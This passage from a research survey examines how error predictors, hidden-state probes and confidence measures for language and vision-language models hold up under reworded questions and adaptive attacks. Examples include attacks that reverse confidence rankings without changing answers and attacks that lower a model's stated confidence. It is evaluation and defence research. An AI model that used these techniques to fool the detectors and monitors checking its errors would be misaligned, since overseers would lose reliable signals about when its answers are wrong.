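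| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean questions answered correctly | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites of those questions | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Rewrites that caused an error | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| AUROC, margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three features | 0.953 | 0.910 |

For Qwen, the AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.959 on each of the six held-out types of rewrite. Adding the type as a feature didn't help. In a separate test that used different questions for training and testing but allowed all types in training, the AUROC was 0.952 without the type and 0.951 with it. This suggests that the three features carried most of the useful information about the different rewrites, which is encouraging for transfer.

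Margin alone can't distinguish between a question's six rewrites, because they all share the same clean question. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared failed and successful rewrites of the same question. Displacement was larger for the failed rewrite in 68% of pairs, and gain was larger in 78%. The sum of the two, after scaling them to be comparable, ranked 81% of pairs correctly, which shows that the predictor had learned more than which questions were difficult.

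These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same MMLU results, including those for the rewrites they later held out. Qwen's AUROC ranged from 0.877 to 0.953 across the later layers they tried, so the choice matters. They also used an AI system to apply a strict test of whether the task stayed the same to a sample of the rewrites, and it rejected every example of the three types that restructure sentences. The AUROC was almost the same for the rewrites that passed (0.953) and those that failed (0.961), but some of the recorded errors may be reasonable answers to changed questions.

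In a harder test, Hu and colleagues applied the Qwen predictor, without retraining, to 604 rewrites of questions from a new dataset, ReClor, which tests logical reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.926, below the 0.956 for margin alone. It predicted an average risk of 10.0%, or about 60 errors, but only 15 rewrites (2.5%) caused one. The predictor therefore rated ReClor as riskier than MMLU, where the error rate was 8.1%, although ReClor was much safer. An operator who had used these probabilities to set a threshold for withholding answers would have withheld far too many.

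The ranking result is uncertain because there were few errors. Moving one error from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by about 0.067, more than twice the gap between the two methods. A version of the predictor that used the displacement at both layers instead of gain had an AUROC of 0.978, but Hu and colleagues developed it after seeing the first ReClor result. For Gemma, they fixed both versions in advance, and the AUROCs were 0.934 with gain and 0.969 without it.

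This predictor is hard to use in a deployed system mainly because it needs the clean question. An operator who receives only the altered question can't calculate any of the three features. The method also assumes that the model answers the clean question correctly. Qwen answered 101 of the 500 clean questions wrongly, so the test excludes their 606 rewrites. If Qwen also got all of those rewrites wrong, they would make up about three quarters of its errors on the full set of rewrites. The method is better suited to developers who want to find which rewrites of known questions are likely to make a model answer wrongly.

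The six rewrites were also published in advance, and nobody had searched for versions that would make Qwen or Gemma fail. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues used the predictor to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions. About 20% of the rewrites it selected caused errors, compared with 2.5% of those in a low-risk control group. The predictor's AUROC among the selected rewrites was 0.886, which is still good but lower than in the main test. The search did not use the model's answers to the candidate rewrites, so it is milder than the searched attacks described earlier.

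### Hidden-state classifiers on reworded questions

A probe trained on one wording can fail on another because the rewording weakens the information in the hidden states, or because it leaves the information there in a form that the probe's weights no longer match. Haller and colleagues found that typing errors, unusual word order and translation weakened the information, since even probes trained on the altered text did worse.

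The result was different for negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on them, but when Haller and colleagues retrained a non-linear probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the original ones. So the models still represented whether a negated statement was true, and the old probes had learned the wrong pattern. Developers can fix this kind of failure by training probes on more varied data, but that doesn't help if the model has lost the information.

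A larger or more accurate target model did not prevent probes from deteriorating. Among the models Haller and colleagues compared, the non-linear probe deteriorated fastest on the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and slowest on Gemma-3 4B. It also deteriorated at a similar rate on the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. These probes predicted whether a statement was true, which is a related but different task from predicting the model's own errors.

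Without retraining, a predictor can fall almost to chance when the questions are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a linear classifier meant to detect honesty in models that had been fine-tuned on wrong answers. For all five model designs tested, its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The classifier had probably learned something specific to the original wording or to the unusual fine-tuning, so the AUROC may fall less for classifiers trained on ordinary models.

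In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt in ways that made it answer some of them wrongly. Linear probes trained to detect these errors under one kind of prompt could also detect them under another. The prompts were ordinary ones that no search had selected to mislead the model or the probe. The errors were also alike, since the model had shown in every case that it knew the answer.

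Detectors often do moderately worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *DRIFT* (2026) trains a hidden-state detector on each of four datasets and tests it on the others. Most AUROCs on unseen datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. The layer was the same throughout, because an operator wouldn't have the information needed to choose the best one for each test dataset. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports average AUROC losses of 8.6 to 11.7% for three hidden-state detectors moved to unseen datasets.

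More varied training errors may reduce the loss. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a probe trained on pairs of original and deliberately corrupted responses. The corruptions swap names, change numbers, add or remove negation, or make claims that go too far. For Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, probes trained on one type of corruption had AUROCs between 0.651 and 0.672, while a probe trained on all four had 0.710. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved passages, the best single-type probe had 0.543 and the probe trained on all four had 0.571. These corruptions change the response instead of the question, so the experiment is stronger evidence for varied training in general than for any particular defence against attacks.

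### Why some predictors transfer and others don't

Whether a predictor works on a new attack probably depends most on whether the same warning signs accompany errors under both attacks. Lookalike characters tend to make the target model uncertain, so a predictor trained on them using the entropy-based confidence described earlier learns that low confidence means a likely error. A distractor can instead produce a tie between two names, which gave an entropy-based confidence of 0.85 in the Elway and Dean example. The predictor would therefore predict that the answer is correct. A predictor trained on distractors might flag every answer from the passage's last sentence, which would not help against lookalikes.

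A predictor can transfer easily between attacks with different names if they produce similar errors, as PIFGSM and PGD do but AddSent and TriviaQA do not. This suggests that developers should test new versions of a familiar attack, such as the moved distractors that defeated Jia and Liang's retrained model.

The features available to the predictor matter too. Hu and colleagues can compare each rewrite with the clean question, so they can directly measure how much the rewrite changed the model's internal state, but a deployed predictor has only the altered question. The high AUROCs in their study therefore don't contradict the failures on AddSent.

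Studies can also reach different conclusions about whether the same predictor transfers because they measure different things. On a mixture of clean and unfamiliar questions, a predictor can gain coverage by learning which questions are unfamiliar. Measuring balanced accuracy on one attack rules out that shortcut, and comparing versions of the same question also removes the effect of question difficulty. Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show that the probabilities are right, as the ReClor test showed.

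### The table a new study should report

To test transfer properly, a study should train a separate predictor on each attack and test every predictor on all the attacks. The table below shows this design for the four attack types introduced at the start. "Seen" means the predictor's training data included that type of input.

| Training data | Clean | Lookalikes | Word substitutions | Paraphrases | Distractors |
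|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MaxProb) | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Clean only | Seen | Held out | Held out | Held out | Held out |
| Clean and lookalikes | Seen | Seen | Held out | Held out | Held out |
| Clean and word substitutions | Seen | Held out | Seen | Held out | Held out |
| Clean and paraphrases | Seen | Held out | Held out | Seen | Held out |
| Clean and distractors | Seen | Held out | Held out | Held out | Seen |
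| Clean and all attacks except the one tested | Seen | Held out | Held out | Held out | Held out |
| Clean and all attacks | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen |

Researchers would fill each cell with an AUROC and its confidence interval. They should also report the error rate among the answers kept, using a threshold chosen without data from the held-out attack, because a predictor can rank answers well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Above each column, they should give the target model's error rate and number of errors, so readers can see when a score depends on only a few errors.

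The row that leaves out only the tested attack is the closest to real use, where a developer would normally train the predictor on every available attack and then encounter a new one. Comparing this row with the last row shows how much worse the predictor does when it hasn't seen the attack, and comparing it with MaxProb shows whether the predictor is worth using.

Every row should use the same number of training answers, because otherwise a predictor trained on several attacks could score higher just from having more data. Researchers should split the questions by passage before they make the attacks, and choose features, layers and settings without looking at results for the held-out attack. At least one column should test a changed version of a familiar attack, such as one that puts distractors at the start of the passage.

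The experiment takes little compute if the target model is small. SQuAD's development set has 10,570 questions, so one clean and four attacked versions require 52,850 answers from the target model, which developers can reuse for every row of the table. The table needs only ten trained predictors, because the row that leaves out the tested attack uses four and each of the other trained rows uses one. With lengths and probabilities as features, small random forests would train in seconds or minutes. Using LIME weights would take far more compute, because 2,048 altered copies per question would require about 108 million runs of the target model.

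## When the attacker targets the confidence or the error predictor

The attacks in the transfer tests were designed without regard to the error predictor. An adaptive attack targets the confidence measure or the error predictor, which makes it a harder test. The attacker may try to make the target model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Or the attacker may leave every answer unchanged and alter only the confidence, so that the system withholds right answers and shows wrong ones.

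An attack that seeks only a wrong answer can stop as soon as the answer changes. Suppose the target model then assigns a probability of 0.46 to the wrong answer, "Jeff Dean", and 0.44 to the correct one, "John Elway". MaxProb is low and the margin is only 0.02, so a predictor that uses either number would probably flag the answer. If the attacker continues until "Jeff Dean" has a probability of 0.95, the answer looks reliable by both measures.

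An attacker can sometimes spoil a model's confidence with a smaller change to the input than it would take to change the answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, point out that an ordinary attack fails completely if it doesn't change the answer. An attack on the confidence does some harm as soon as one wrong answer receives higher confidence than one right answer. An operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice this attack.

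A small example shows how accuracy can stay the same while the ranking becomes useless.

| Question | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is 60% before and after the attack. The three right and two wrong answers in the table form six right-wrong pairs. Before the attack, the right answer has the higher confidence in all six, so the AUROC is 1. Afterwards, the wrong answer to question 4 has higher confidence than all three right answers, which leaves three pairs in the correct order and an AUROC of 0.5. A system with a cut-off of 0.65 would show only the three right answers before the attack, but would also show the wrong answer to question 4 afterwards. If the attacker also raised the confidence of the answer to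 question 5 above 0.90, the AUROC would be 0, and raising the cut-off would remove the right answers before the wrong ones.

### Early results from image recognition

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked image classifiers trained on ImageNet, lowering their confidence in correct labels and raising it in wrong ones without changing any predicted label. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve when the attack could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The last column is the area expected from a random ranking, which equals the classifier's error rate.

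| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | Area before | Area after | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.301 | 0.223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.360 | 0.229 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.298 | 0.265 |

All five classifiers ended up with a ranking worse than random. The attackers did not use the classifiers' internals. They worked from ten other ResNet50 models, which may be why ResNet50 was affected most. They needed the correct label of each image, or another model that could supply it. With full access to ResNet50, they raised its area to 0.555 with changes of at most 0.5% of the range.

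A selector trained to decide which answers to keep was also vulnerable. SelectiveNet, a classifier with a built-in selector, kept its answers for about 78% of the images in one test, and 0.67% of those answers were wrong. Attacking the selector raised that error rate to 7.72%. Attacking MaxProb instead raised it to 8.29%, even though the system still used the selector to decide which answers to keep. The classifier's error rate on all the images was 6.5%, so under either attack the operator would have had a lower error rate by keeping every answer.

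Attack detectors have a similar history. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use. They concluded that attacked inputs are much harder to detect than researchers had thought, and that properties once believed to be inherent in attacked images are not.

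### Why detection is nearly as hard as resisting the attack

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Here, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *ε* on an input if it answers the clean version correctly and, for every altered version within distance *ε*, either answers correctly or rejects it.

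Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists attacks of half the size. It works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the input, which may have been altered. If the detector gives an answer, use it.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within *ε*/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the answer to that.

Suppose the attacker moved the input by at most *ε*/2. The clean input is then within the search range, and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an input that the detector accepts. That input is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the clean input, and the detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so the new classifier is right.

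The search would usually take far too long to be practical, but it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power, so even a very slow classifier with much higher accuracy under attack would be a surprise. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. One claim implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attacks for which the best known classifier reached 30%. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the 14 were tested only on fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account.

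The proof assumes that distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It also assumes that the attack is the worst possible within the allowed distance, that the detector accepts the clean input and answers it correctly, and that the search has unlimited computing time.

A target model combined with an error predictor and a threshold is a detector in this sense, so the argument can apply to it. The number of substituted words is a suitable distance if the substitutions leave the right answer unchanged. A system that withstood any four substitutions would then imply the existence of a slow system that answered correctly after any two. The argument fits distractor sentences less well, because adding a sentence and removing one are different changes.

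Tramèr's bound can help check ambitious claims. Suppose a target model answers 82% of clean questions correctly, and its error predictor flags 5% of the right answers and catches 95% of errors under the worst attack of a given size. The system is then robust on at least 100 − 18 − 5 − 5 = 72% of questions, which implies a classifier with 72% accuracy under any attack of half the size. If no known model comes close to that accuracy, the 95% figure probably reflects weak attacks. A predictor that catches only a third of errors implies a classifier with about 10% accuracy, which is unremarkable.

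The argument is less informative about most published error predictors, because researchers usually report an average over particular attacks, and a single AUROC gives no useful bound. Tramèr's definition also allows a detector to reject any altered input without penalty, so a system that withheld every attacked answer would count as robust. The operator of such a system would lose many right answers, which may be the goal of an attacker who lowers the confidence in right answers.

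### Lowering the percentage a language model states

An attacker can target a language model's stated confidence even when the model returns only text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* tests this mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from each of three datasets: TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The attacks used only the models' replies and aimed to lower the confidence percentage the models stated.

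On a test of judging whether film reviews were positive, attacks that did not target confidence reduced accuracy but lowered the model's stated confidence by at most 5%. So the idea that ordinary attacks tend to produce low-confidence errors does not hold for stated confidence. The average percentage the model stated stayed within 15% of its original value even when most of the words in a question were missing.

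Attacks aimed at the confidence had a larger effect, though it was moderate on average. The table shows results for two larger models, averaged over the three datasets and several ways of asking for the percentage.

| Model and attack | Average drop in confidence (points) | Questions with a drop | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, random word changes | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
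| Llama-3-70B, changes to influential words | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o, random word changes | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, changes to influential words | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |

When confidence fell, it fell by an average of 11 to 14 points for these models. The attacks often changed answers, although they did not aim to.

Another attack added an optimised string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model. In the worst case, this lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points. The average drop over all settings was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words about uncertainty lowered confidence by less than a point on average for both models, but they still changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's right answers. The optimised strings changed 56%, so most of the changed answers cannot be attributed to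 the optimisation.

Four defences did little to help Llama-3-8B against a more natural-sounding version of the added text:

- Paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's confidence even when there was no attack, in 34 to 92% of cases depending on the setting.
- SmoothLLM, which runs the model on randomly altered copies of the prompt, did the same in 71.5 to 100% of cases.
- A filter for improbable text let most of the successful attacks through in most settings.
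- LLM-Guard, another filter, had the same weakness.

These results show that attackers can lower stated confidence, but the results are only indirect evidence about error prediction. None of the attacks was designed to raise confidence in wrong answers, and the main results do not include an AUROC. If confidence fell equally for right and wrong answers, a fixed threshold would withhold too many answers, but the ranking of answers by confidence would not change.

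### Reversing the ranking without changing an answer

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) measures the ranking directly in four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about images. For each model, the study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value in the image by at most 8/255 of its range, but had to keep every word of the answer the same.

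They tested seven confidence measures on all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The averages below are calculated from their individual results.

| Confidence measure | Average AUROC, clean | Average AUROC, attacked | Highest AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
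| Stability when the model's internal state changes | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| A variant of the stability measure | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Combination of individual measures | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Probe tied to the answer | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

An AUROC of 0.02 means nearly every wrong answer had higher confidence than nearly every right one. Combining measures gave no protection. The probe tied to the answer was the most robust to attack, but it was the weakest on clean images, and its AUROC stayed above 0.5 in only one of the twelve combinations.

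These figures are a worst case because the attacker knew which answers were right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know this and tried to lower high confidence and raise low confidence. Against the two ordinary probes, this attack gave AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.46. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.78 would give 0.22, so the attacker achieved much of what reversal alone could.

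An operator could use a threshold on the combined measure to withhold low-confidence answers. With a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images, the accuracy of InternVL, one of the models tested, rose on the POPE dataset from 89.5% across all answers to 96.1% among accepted ones. An attack aimed at a different measure, the token probabilities, lowered accuracy among accepted answers to 65.4%, and one aimed at the combined measure lowered it to 42.8%. Under the attack on the combined measure, all twelve combinations of model and dataset did worse with the threshold than without it.

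The attack hardly transferred between models. Altered images that lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the original model lowered it by at most 0.05 on any other. Applying the same change to every image had little more effect than random noise. An attacker would therefore need the model's weights and a separate computation for each image. The attacks of Galil and El-Yaniv transferred much better, perhaps because the classifiers they attacked were all trained on the same task and images.

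Randomised smoothing, which averages the confidence over noisy copies of the image, failed against attacks that took it into account. In one test with LLaVA, another of the models, the end-of-answer probe with smoothing had an AUROC of 0.808 on clean images and 0.784 under an attack that ignored smoothing, but only 0.200 under an attack adapted to it. Adaptive attacks brought the AUROC to 0.20 or lower in all five smoothing tests, which covered two of the four models.

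Training probes to resist the attack made them less informative on clean images. For Gemma on POPE, the most lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had decided in advance that a successful probe must keep an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and remain informative on clean images. No probe did both, and the closest reached 0.536. Compressing the images as low-quality JPEGs left 38 to 76% of the attacker's control over one probe's confidence and changed 3 to 36% of the model's answers. The researchers did not test an attack designed to survive compression.

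The collapse was less complete for long answers, typically 25 to 97 tokens. For these, the two ordinary probes kept AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62 on two models but fell below 0.5 on the other two. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not fully test measures that compare several replies. Text may be harder to attack in this way than images, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly but has to change text by whole characters or words.

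### What a fair test must disclose

The result can depend on what the attacker has access to. Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed the image, question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and asked it to judge whether the answer was right. The verifier predicts errors without using the target model's internals. The table shows averages over nine pairs of target model and verifier.

| What the attacker could use | Verifier's AUROC |
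|---|---|
| No attack | 0.688 |
| The target model only | 0.589 |
| The verifier's yes-or-no decisions | 0.620 |
| The verifier's scores | 0.496 |
| The verifier's internals | 0.223 |

The second and third rows are too close to rank, but the overall decline is clear. A developer who tested only the second row could report that a separate verifier resists attack, while one who tested only the last could report that it fails completely. A fair report therefore has to state what access the attacker had to the target model (its text, probabilities or weights) and, separately, to the error predictor. It should also give the number of queries allowed, since an attacker who sees only scores or decisions learns more with each query.

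The report should state separately whether the attacker knows the right answers, and give results for both cases. An attacker who knows them can push each answer's confidence in the most harmful direction. This gives a useful worst case but may overstate the danger in practice.

Researchers should also state the attacker's goal and the limits on the changes, including whether the model's answer had to stay the same and how they checked that the correct answer was still correct. If they tested a defence, they should say whether they redesigned the attack to overcome it. Random changes of the same size make a good control, as the random words in the stated-confidence study showed. Researchers should keep questions on which the attack failed in the results, because removing them makes the attack look stronger than it was.

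The scores that Wu and colleagues published in 2021 apply only to an attacker who ignores the error predictor. The predictor's accuracy against an adaptive attacker has not been measured.
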